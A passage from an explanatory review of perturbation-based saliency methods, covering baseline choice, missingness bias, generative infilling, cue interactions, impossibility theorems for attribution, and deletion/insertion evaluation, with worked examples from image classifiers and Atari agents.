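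SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a method that Puri and colleagues published in 2020, concentrates on the chosen action. According to *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, it first applies a softmax to the action scores and takes $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the chosen action after the perturbation. It then leaves out the chosen action, turns the scores of the remaining ones into probabilities as well, and measures how much these have changed by their Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The attribution combines the two:

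$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is high only if both are high. The perturbation must make the chosen action less likely without much changing the relative probabilities of the other actions.

For the spot that lowered all three scores, $\Delta p$ is zero, so the attribution is zero. For the spot that affected only "left", the probability of that action falls from 0.58 to 0.33 and the other two keep their proportions, so $K = 1$ and the attribution is 0.39. A perturbation that produced the same fall by raising only the score of "right" would have an attribution of about 0.37. This is only slightly lower because the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$ stays close to the smaller of the two, which here is $\Delta p$.

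The SARFA values better explain why the agent moved left, while the spot that lowered all three scores helps explain the agent's estimate of its overall situation. In the deep Q-networks that *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tested, each action's score also reflects how promising the situation is, so a drop in all the scores means that this estimate has fallen. The paper compared five methods and found that explaining the choice of action and explaining the estimate of the situation called for different kinds of map.

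## What does it mean to remove part of an image?

In the bird example, the classifier's score for the photograph without the head depends on what replaces the head. A classifier needs a value for every pixel, and black is a value like any other. A perturbation method therefore always substitutes something, and the drop in score it records, $f(x) - f(x_m)$, combines two effects: the loss of the evidence in the covered pixels and the substitute's own effect on the score. The drop alone doesn't show how large each effect is. Suppose a grey square over the head lowers the score by 0.4. Losing the head may account for 0.3 of this, with the other 0.1 due to the square looking like part of a machine. Or the square may resemble a feather pattern and raise the score, in which case losing the head lowered it by more than 0.4.

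### Black, mean colour, blur, noise and generated content

| Substitute | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Colour and detail, except where the image was already black | Dark shapes, with sharp edges unless the mask fades out |
| Mean colour of the training images | Colour and detail, except where the image was already close to that colour | Flat patches without texture, often with sharp edges |
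| Blur | Fine texture and small shapes | The rough colours and outlines of what was there |
| Noise | Colour and detail | A fine texture that photographs rarely contain, different on every draw |
| Generated content | The original pixels, and usually the object | A plausible object or background that another model selected |

Black is a popular replacement for removed pixels because an input of zero seems neutral. But Brunke and colleagues point out that even an all-zero input produces activations, because the layers of a network usually add constants of their own. Zero also doesn't always mean black, because many programs subtract the mean colour of the training images before they pass a picture to the network. RISE applies its masks after this step, so its hidden pixels take the mean colour. Applying the masks before the subtraction would turn those pixels black.

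A flat colour also cannot remove a region that already has that colour. If the baseline is black, covering a black sheep barely changes the image, so the sheep gets an attribution near zero however much the model relies on it.

A weak blur can leave enough evidence for the model to recognize the image. Brunke and colleagues note that earlier work used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 pixels, and that a picture blurred this much can still have a high probability for its class. They used 10 pixels, which brought the probability close to zero. Noise destroys the evidence but can itself lead the model to a confident answer. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that can assign 91% confidence to an image of pure noise.

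A common test of a baseline is whether an image made entirely of it scores near zero for the class. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but perturbation methods rarely show the model the whole baseline. They usually show it a mixture of the baseline and the original image, which can contain patterns found in neither, such as black squares scattered over a photograph.

### How much the map depends on the choice

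Brunke and colleagues computed RISE maps for ResNet-50 with black, grey, white, mean-colour and blurred baselines. They kept only images whose maps had converged, so that random error from the masks would not be mistaken for an effect of the baseline. In one photograph, changing the baseline altered how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one baseline and its feet with another. They show four such images, which demonstrate that the map can change a great deal but not how often it does. They also found that changing the baseline can reverse which of two saliency methods scores better in a test.

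Satellite and aerial images make it easier to see that zero is an arbitrary value for removed pixels. These images often include bands outside visible light, and Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that a zero in a thermal image has no physical meaning. Some radiation is always present in the near-infrared bands too, so no real scene could produce a patch of zeros there. They call for baselines suited to each band.

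They also give an example in ordinary colour. A model assigned a probability of 0.90 to "agricultural land" for an aerial photograph, and covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised it to 0.99. Occlusion would therefore give the covered fields an attribution of −0.09, implying that they were evidence against "agricultural land". The remaining fields can explain why the probability did not fall, but not why it rose.

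Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these experiments in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They use "missingness" to mean the absence of features from an input, and "missingness bias" to mean the distortion introduced by whatever replaces those features. They blacked out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. The model classified one masked photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of black squares resembles.

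This happened across their sample of 10,000 photographs. Once a quarter of each image was blacked out, most new predictions had little to do with the original class. With half blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important squares first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. They report similar results for other fills, other patch sizes and superpixels.

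LIME fits its linear model to the scores of images like these. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight baseline colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs. The overlap was hardly greater than between random explanations. A single run with the default grey doesn't show how much the explanation depends on the colour.

### Leaving patches out

A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it needs a value for every pixel. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers combine the tokens through attention, a weighted average that works for any number of them, so a program can remove a patch by dropping its token and running the network on the rest.

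Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer. Most of its predictions stayed the same even with large parts of the image removed. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For example, the model classified one version of the flatworm as "sea slug". The predictions also stayed spread over the classes instead of concentrating in "maze" and "crossword".

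Dropping tokens removes the need to choose a colour. LIME explanations of the transformer therefore agree perfectly across the eight baselines, but this agreement does not show whether they are right. An incomplete set of tokens is still unlike the training data, and because the remaining tokens keep their positions, the network could still use the shape of the gap. The evidence for the method is that the network's predictions remain sensible. Dropping tokens also requires access to the model's internals, which gives up the main convenience of perturbation methods, and it cannot remove anything smaller than a patch.

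### Accidents of training

A masked image is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. The usual complaint is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because evidence disappeared or because the image was strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this complaint is too weak. For one particular trained model, they see no ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the output. On their view, a model's response to strange inputs is still part of its behaviour, and a model that handled masked inputs more sensibly would be a different model with different training data.

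They think a better argument is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that training started from. Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for a word, a program replaces the word with a mask symbol that never occurs in the training data and takes the difference between the two outputs. If models from two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the mask symbol 0.5 and 0.9, the attributions are 0.45 and 0.05, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

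Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They don't claim that the attribution is false. "The score falls by 0.4 when this square turns grey" is true of the model whatever the reason, and it is what an engineer worried about dirt on a camera lens needs to know. The objection applies when someone reads the same number as "the head supplied 0.4 of the evidence". Most people read saliency maps that way, so the objection applies to the usual use of these maps.

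Out-of-distribution queries also leave perturbation explanations open to deliberate manipulation.

### Training on masked inputs

If the problem is that the model has never seen masked inputs, one can train it on some. Hase and colleagues added to every training batch a second copy of each text, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The differences between ways of hiding a word almost disappeared. These experiments cover only text, but Jain and colleagues found a similar effect with images. After they retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions changed much less often when patches were removed. The same training made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens.

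This is a good repair for a team about to train a model that it knows it will want to explain. It is much less useful for checking a finished model, because the map explains the retrained model instead. A classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag might learn to use the mane as well once the tag is often hidden. The retrained model's map would look reassuring even though the original classifier still depended on the tag. The unchanged labels are also a concern. If a mask covers the whole bird and the label is still "flicker", training rewards the network for guessing from the branches.

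### Weighting by how normal the image looks

Qiu and colleagues correct the saliency calculation without changing the model. A separate network gives every masked image an inlier score $s$, which estimates how well it fits the training data. The score depends on how close the image's features are to those of the nearest class, and is scaled so that the original photograph gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. Their version of RISE weights each mask by $f(x_m)\,s$ instead of $f(x_m)$.

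Multiplying the output by $s$ treats an unreliable score as a low score. This is clearest in their version of occlusion, which computes the attribution as $f(x) - f(x_m)\,s$. Suppose the original image scores 0.9 and covering a patch of sky leaves the output at 0.9, but the covered image looks a little unusual, with $s = 0.8$. The sky then gets an attribution of $0.9 - 0.72 = 0.18$, although covering it didn't change the model's output. An ordinary weighted average, which divides by the sum of the weights, would avoid this by giving unusual images less weight.

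The results are mixed as well. One test was the deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the model's output as a program removes pixels in order of attribution. A lower score is better. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the weighting improved the score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.113. On Pascal VOC, a smaller collection, it worsened the score from 0.187 to 0.212. Qiu and colleagues emphasise an adjusted deletion score, which improved on both datasets. But the adjustment multiplies the output by the same inlier score that the method uses, so it favours the method by design.

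### Filling the gap with generated content

Instead of discounting strange images, one can try not to make them. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, introduced the use of a generative model to fill the hidden region with content that suits the rest of the picture. If $x_S$ is the visible part and $q$ is the infilling model, the score of the partly hidden image becomes an average over possible fills $z$:

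$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, z)\big].$$

This definition is appealing because it estimates the classifier's score without information about what was in the gap. But the score now depends on how well $q$ can predict the missing content from the rest of the image. Suppose a classifier uses only the bird's head and gives 0.9 if the head belongs to the right species and 0.1 otherwise. When the head is hidden, the infilling model uses the body to identify the species and paints the right head three times out of four. The average score is 0.7, so the head gets an attribution of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 instead of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

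The importance that the head loses shifts to the body. If only the background is visible, the infilling model might paint the right head one time in twenty, giving an average score of 0.14. Revealing the body raises the average to 0.7, so the body appears to contribute 0.56 to a classifier that ignores it. This apparent contribution comes from the correlation between birds' heads and bodies, which the map wrongly attributes to the classifier. Infilling can also hide a classifier's reliance on a false cue. An infilling model that has seen many horse pictures with a copyright tag may paint the tag back in, and the map would then miss the fault it was supposed to find.

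An instruction to the infilling model can prevent this. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with natural background such as ice or water. The detector then found no seal in 36 of 44 photographs. When they instead kept the seals and generated new surroundings, from deserts to offices, detection failed in only 42 of 660 pictures. These results are good evidence that the detector relies on the animals and hardly needs the ice around them. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also credit fine details of the seal's form, but removing a whole seal removes its outline, colour and texture together, so it can't show which of these the detector uses.

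They also judged by eye that the edited images were in-distribution. Qiu and colleagues had warned that a fill can look right to people and still be unusual for the network. This may have happened in the seal study, where two fills that looked alike gave opposite results. One led to no detection, and the other to a detection with a confidence of 0.45, just above the cut-off of 0.40. A simple control would be to regenerate an equally large patch of empty ice. If the output changes there too, part of the effect comes from the fill.

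Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, checked the influence of the infilling model more thoroughly. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. Their method, counterfactual semantic saliency, removes one object from a scene and measures how much the meaning of the model's one-sentence description changes. Across 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes, the models' descriptions depended more on large and central objects than human descriptions did, and less on the presence of people.

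These differences between models and people could have come from Nano Banana 2, the image editor that removed the objects. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated all 1,306 edits with MAT, an older infilling model of a different design, and evaluated all 19 vision-language models again. The differences remained. The researchers also measured changes outside the removed object, because Nano Banana 2 sometimes edits outside its mask. In one scene, it removed both a television and the pink glow on the wall around it. Such changes were only weakly related to the object's size and could not explain the models' sensitivity to large objects.

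The check supports conclusions about averages over many scenes, but a saliency map usually explains a single image, and the two infilling models could still rank the objects in one scene differently. Someone who needs to trust one map can fill the same region several times, with more than one infilling model, and see whether the attribution changes.

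## What can be concluded from a map that was computed correctly?

With a sensible baseline, enough masks and correct code, the attributions are exactly the quantities the method defines. People can still draw conclusions from them that do not follow, as an example with two cues shows.

### Either cue, or both

Imagine two classifiers that output 1 for "horse" and 0 for anything else. The "either" model outputs 1 if a photograph contains a mane or a copyright tag. The "both" model outputs 1 only if the photograph contains both. Each model receives the same photograph, which has a mane and a tag.

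| Visible cues | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Mane only | 1 | 0 |
| Tag only | 1 | 0 |
| Mane and tag | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion hides one cue at a time. In the "either" model, the other cue keeps the output at 1, so each cue gets an attribution of 0. In the "both" model, hiding either cue drops the output to 0, so each cue gets an attribution of 1.

Each cue has a Shapley value of one half in both models. This value is the cue's average contribution over the orders in which the cues can appear. In the "either" model, the first cue to appear adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In the "both" model, only the second cue adds 1. Each cue comes first in one order and second in the other, so the averages are the same.

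Anyone who plans to crop the tag out of the photograph needs to know which of these models they have, because cropping leaves the "either" model's score at 1 but lowers the "both" model's score to 0. The Shapley values are one half for each cue in both models, and LIME with equal weights gives the same values. RISE at $p = 0.5$ gives each cue 1 in the "either" model and 0.5 in the "both" model, but both values are 0.25 above the model's mean score, so the two heatmaps look alike after rescaling.

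Occlusion distinguishes these two models, but it can't distinguish the "either" model from one that outputs 1 for every picture, because hiding one of two visible cues changes neither model's output. This matters when people look for false cues. The "either" model would call a tagged photograph of a cow a horse, yet occlusion gives the tag a score of zero in every photograph where a mane is also visible.

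The missing information is the interaction between the cues, which is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the cues in $S$ visible, the interaction is

$$I = v(\{\text{mane, tag}\}) - v(\{\text{mane}\}) - v(\{\text{tag}\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The value of $I$ is −1 in the "either" model, where the cues are redundant, and +1 in the "both" model, where each cue has an effect only when the other is present. For the bird's head and body, it is −0.2, which is the overlap that the methods divided differently. A map with one number per region cannot show $I$. A program can report it separately, but fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, and some effects appear only when three or more regions change together.

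Comparing the occlusion values with the Shapley values is a check that takes less computation. A cue with a high Shapley value and an occlusion value near zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the picture. Finding that substitute still requires hiding regions together.

### Small changes and the impossibility theorems

The two-cue example removes a cue completely, but people also use attributions to predict the effect of smaller changes, such as whether a redder stripe would make the flicker label more likely. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods, users cannot reliably predict such effects from the attributions unless they know more about the model.

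The theorems apply to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. If the baseline is a collection of inputs instead of a single image, the method subtracts the average output over the collection. Linearity here concerns models that are a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For such a model, a linear method gives feature $j$ the same attribution it would give if $f_j$ were the whole model.

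For a model of this additive form, the two properties together determine every attribution. Linearity reduces the problem to a model with one feature, and completeness then leaves only one possible value:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j).$$

Here $X_j$ is the feature's value in an input from the baseline. The attribution depends on the function's value at the actual input and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope at the actual input.

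Suppose the feature is the amount of red in the flicker's stripe, on a scale from 0 to 1. The photograph has 0.6 and the baseline has 0. Three models give a score of 0.1 with no red and 0.7 when the red is 0.6. In the first, the score keeps rising as the stripe gets redder. In the second, it levels off before the red reaches 0.6. In the third, it peaks at 0.9 when the red is 0.4 and is already falling at 0.6. The attribution is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in all three, so a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. Nor does a zero attribution mean that changing the feature leaves the output unchanged. If a model scores 0.7 both with no red and when the red is 0.6, the attribution is zero even if the score changes steeply around 0.6.

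Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when feature $j$ changes by at most $\delta$ from its present value, such as "rising" or "falling". Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models that rise and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models that fall. The user sees only the attribution and decides on "falling" with probability $h(\phi)$. The quality of this rule depends on how it does on the least favourable model of each kind:

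$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. A perfect rule has 1 for both, while a coin flip has 0.5 for both. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method, and any rule $h$,

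$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1,$$

so no rule guarantees more than guessing does.

The proof requires a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. If a user who sees that attribution assigns probability $h$ to "falling", the chance of being right is $1-h$ for the rising model and $h$ for the falling one, and these add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every attribution value and every pair of behaviours. They construct each model by fixing its behaviour near the actual input, then changing the function further away until it has the required attribution.

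That construction requires a class of models containing functions that behave as specified within some range around the input and continue outside it in straight pieces. Part of the baseline must also lie outside that range. Reasonably large networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, meet the requirement on the class because such networks can represent any function made of straight pieces. Purely linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

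The result covers SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies it by the distance travelled. It does not cover the plain gradient, LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

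The theorem doesn't cover occlusion either, since its attributions for the bird added up to 0.6 instead of 0.8. That doesn't make it better at this task. In the red stripe example, occlusion would also compare the score at 0.6 with the score at 0, and so give all three models the same 0.6.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training may produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, so they tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. They varied one feature at a time, typically by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attribution predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. In the image tests, each feature was a single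 pixel, and ten pixels were sampled for each test. Making one pixel slightly brighter is a much smaller change than removing a head, so these results are only weak evidence about maps of larger regions.

Their remedy is to define the task first and then query the model directly. One can test whether a horse classifier is sensitive to the brightness of a tag by setting the tag to twenty levels of brightness, running the model on each version and comparing the scores. One can test whether the mane can replace the tag by hiding them separately and together. These queries need no attribution method, and their results can be taken at face value. However, somebody has to think of the tag first, and a saliency map can help with that.

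### From a bright region to a claim about behaviour

People who see a bright region in a saliency map usually recognise an object in it and conclude that the model has learned something about that object. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied this inference in research on game-playing agents. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these contained 46 claims. All 46 relied on reading the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

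Some of these claims would be hard to test. One paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, and that representation results in a certain behaviour. Once a claim has all three parts, researchers can change the game and check whether the expected pattern follows.

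Their best-known test concerns Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good player opens a tunnel through one part of the wall and sends the ball through it to destroy bricks from behind. Trained agents do this too, and their saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel. This brightness does not by itself show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

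In its fixed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it moves the paddle to send the ball there. If so, a tunnel in another part of the wall should be salient too. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a program set the position of every object. They shifted the bricks sideways, with and without the ball and paddle, and also mirrored the scene. The game drew each altered scene, so the frames contained no grey squares or blurred patches.

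The bright area did not follow the tunnel. It changed in shape and strength even when the ball, paddle and bricks were mirrored together, which kept their relative positions the same. So neither the presence of a tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain the original map.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A blur is a distortion, which changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Mirroring the scene changes the state but preserves the concept under test, in this case the tunnel. A "fat-hand" intervention, such as moving the player's character, changes the state and accidentally also alters the concept. Most perturbation maps rely on distortions, so they cannot directly test a claim about tunnels.

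One can object that the map was correct and the observer made the mistake. The map showed that blurring certain pixels changed the action scores in one frame, and nothing in the experiment contradicts that. The observer added that the pixels mattered because they formed a tunnel, and that the same would hold for other tunnels. A narrower claim might still be true, because if tunnels nearly always opened on one side during training, the agent could have learned to aim only at those. The test measured saliency at the moved tunnel, so it would also help to count how often the agent sends the ball there.

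This objection shows that the map isn't wrong, but the map still isn't evidence for the claim, because it would look the same whether the agent had learned about tunnels in general, tunnels on one side or a particular arrangement of coloured pixels. Of the 46 published claims, 40 went beyond location in this way, so the mistake is evidently easy to make. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are best used for exploration, to suggest hypotheses that experiments can test, and this advice applies whether the fault lies in the map or in how people interpret it.

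### Good predictions and different maps

Researchers sometimes use a model only to learn about the thing it predicts. Psychologists, for example, might train a network to predict people's judgements and then use its saliency maps to find out what people respond to. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether this is justified for judgements of how real an image looks.

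One study used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity. It took six image networks already trained on other data, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. It repeated this training ten times per network, with different random starting weights and data splits. The two best networks reached correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings limits any model to a correlation of about 0.82.

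Maps from repeated training of the same network were similar, with an average correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Between different networks, LIME maps agreed only weakly, and Grad-CAM maps agreed weakly to moderately. For a form of occlusion that covers the image with squares of three sizes, the average correlation was close to zero for every pair of networks except one.

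The exception was a pair of closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19, whose occlusion maps had a correlation of 0.35. But these two were the least suitable for explaining authenticity. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could account for, the VGG predictions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.03 with what remained, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. Two models can therefore produce similar maps because they rely on the same shortcut.

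Re Depaolini and Hasson call the explanations non-identifiable, meaning that good predictions of the ratings do not determine which cues people used. Every map could still be right about its own network. One network may rely on skin texture and another on shadows, and both may predict the ratings because unrealistic images tend to have faults in both. They also averaged the predictions of all 60 trained models, which raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. They could compute a map for this combined model too, but nobody could tell whether it shows the cues people use without independent evidence about what people look at.

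The low agreement between occlusion maps has other possible causes. The smallest squares were only 3 pixels wide, and fine-grained maps can have a low correlation even when they highlight roughly the same objects. For some images, the correlation between networks exceeded 0.5. LIME's simple model explained only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so part of the disagreement between LIME maps may come from LIME itself. The high agreement between training runs shows only that the small added networks were stable, since the underlying networks stayed fixed. The near-zero correlations may exaggerate how differently the networks work, but this would not justify choosing one network's map and presenting it as the human explanation.

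### Cues inside the network

Many explanation methods also assume that evidence stays in place as it passes through a network, so that a position in a late layer corresponds to the same position in the photograph. *Inference Dynamics*, a preprint by Wang and Lu (2026), tests how long this remains true. Wang and Lu found that a visual cue kept influencing an image classifier even after they removed it partway through the network, from the activations at its original location. This does not refute occlusion, because they kept only the cases in which removing the cue from the photograph itself lowered the class logit by at least 0.5.

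They used two collections of composite images with deliberately misleading cues. In Waterbirds, most training pictures of waterbirds have a water background and most pictures of landbirds have a land background. In UrbanCars, both the background and an extra object usually match the type of car. For each photograph $x$ they made a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ with the cue $q$ removed or replaced, and ran the classifier on both. Then they returned to the original run, and at one layer $l$ they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. The rest of the network finished the calculation from there. If $z_c$ is the logit of the predicted class and $z_{l,c}$ is its value after this swap, they measure

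$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

If removing the cue from the photograph lowers the logit by 2 and the swap lowers it by 1.8, $W_l$ is 0.9, and most of the cue's influence still passes through its original location. If the swap lowers the logit by only 0.2, $W_l$ is 0.1, and most of the influence has reached the output by other routes. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive tested layers.

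Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and the classifier (a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer). It typically began between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. Swapping a random region of the same size didn't produce the same pattern, and enlarging the swapped region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it.

Some loss of local control is unavoidable. A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from an extra token that has no location in the image, so changing the image tokens after the last layer can't affect the result. In a convolutional network, each position in a late layer receives information from a large part of the photograph. The informative result is therefore how early lock-in begins, which depends partly on the cut-off of 0.2. Wang and Lu also report that corrections before lock-in gave accuracy 6 to 9 percentage points higher than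 corrections after it on the group of images the classifier handled worst, which suggests that the boundary isn't arbitrary. Their main tests use artificial composites where the cue's location is known beforehand, so it is less clear how often the same thing happens with naturally occurring cues.

Occlusion, RISE and LIME change the photograph before the first layer, so lock-in doesn't affect what they measure. It is a greater concern for Grad-CAM, which takes the activations of a late layer and stretches their grid over the photograph. By that layer, activations at the bird's position may carry information about the water around it, so the map could be bright on the bird even if the classifier depends on the water. Replacing the water in the photograph is a more direct test of that dependence.

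## How can a map be checked when the true explanation is unknown?

Nobody has a list of the pixels a trained network relied on, so a tester can't compare a saliency map with the right answer. The tester can still use the map to make predictions and check them on the model. If the bright pixels matter, replacing them should lower the model's score. If the map reflects what the network learned, scrambling the network's weights should change the map.

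### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests alongside RISE. For the deletion score, a program replaces the highest-ranked few pixels with a baseline, runs the model, and repeats this with the next few until only the baseline is left. With $n$ equal steps, the area under the output curve is roughly the mean output

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

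where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image after $i$ steps. A low score is good, because the output should collapse early if the map ranks the important pixels first. An insertion score starts from the baseline, often a blurred copy of the image, and restores the pixels in the same order. Here a high score is good.

In the bird example, every method ranked the head first, the body second and the background last. Deleting the regions in that order gives outputs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, for a deletion score of 0.23. Restoring them in the same order gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, for an insertion score of 0.83. The opposite order would score 0.57 for deletion and 0.5 for insertion. The scores depend only on the order, so all the methods get the same two scores, although their attributions for the head ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. These tests can't show whether the size of an attribution means anything.

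A deletion score of 0.23 is also hard to interpret by itself, because nobody knows the best possible order for deleting the pixels of a real photograph. Testers therefore compare it with the scores of other maps or of a random order. Even a very low score doesn't prove that the map identifies the evidence. Without a smoothness penalty, a mask search selects scattered pixels that have no visible relation to the bird, yet deleting them would also lower the output quickly.

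### Two pixels and two baselines

The tester, like the maker of the map, has to choose a baseline, and this choice can decide which map scores better. For example, a linear model of two pixels with weights 1 and 2 computes $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$, so its output is 5 for an image with the values 3 and 1. The inputs are normalised so that 0 is the mean colour and black is about −2. Replacing pixel $i$ with the baseline value $b$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b)$.

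| Baseline | Drop from pixel 1 | Drop from pixel 2 | Best pixel to delete first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean colour) | 3 | 2 | Pixel 1 |
| −2 (about black) | 5 | 6 | Pixel 2 |

When deleted pixels are replaced with the mean colour, deleting pixel 1 first gives outputs of 2 and 0, for a deletion score of 1, while deleting pixel 2 first scores 1.5. When they are replaced with black, deleting pixel 2 first gives outputs of −1 and −6, for a score of −3.5, while deleting pixel 1 first scores −3. Lower scores are better, so changing the replacement colour changes which map wins, even though the model and the image stay the same.

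Occlusion computes exactly the drops in this table. An occlusion map therefore wins the deletion test that uses its own baseline, whether mean colour or black, and loses the other. Neither map contains an error, and the deletion score here only shows whether the map and the test share a baseline. In a deep network, pixels interact, so the map and the test match less closely. But if occlusion removes the same patches with the same baseline as the test, its top-ranked patch is still the best first deletion by construction.

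*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for linear models with a baseline of zero. The first pixel deleted is missing from all $n$ steps, the second from $n-1$, and so on, so deleting pixels from the largest $w_i x_i$ to the smallest gives the lowest score. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce this order. RISE does too, because when half the pixels are visible, its value for pixel $i$ is $c + \tfrac{1}{2}(w^\top x + w_i x_i)$, where $c$ is the model's constant and only the $w_i x_i$ term varies between pixels. The plain gradient ranks pixels by $w_i$ alone, so it would delete pixel 2 first and get a worse score.

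Their second proposition is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order when the perturbation adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The noise changes the output by $0.5\,w_i$ on average, whatever the pixel's value, so the best order does depend only on the weights, but it is the reverse of the gradient's order. In the two-pixel model, the gradient's order gives average outputs of 6 and 6.5, while the reverse order gives 5.5 and 6.5, which is better because it is lower. The proposition would hold for noise with a negative mean. Its main lesson, that the best order changes with the perturbation, is still correct.

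### Eleven baselines on a real network

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion scores. Their 11 baselines included single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with a scrambled frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed so much with the baseline that the researchers consider the score unreliable for comparing methods. Someone could pick the baseline that ranks a favoured method first. The rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

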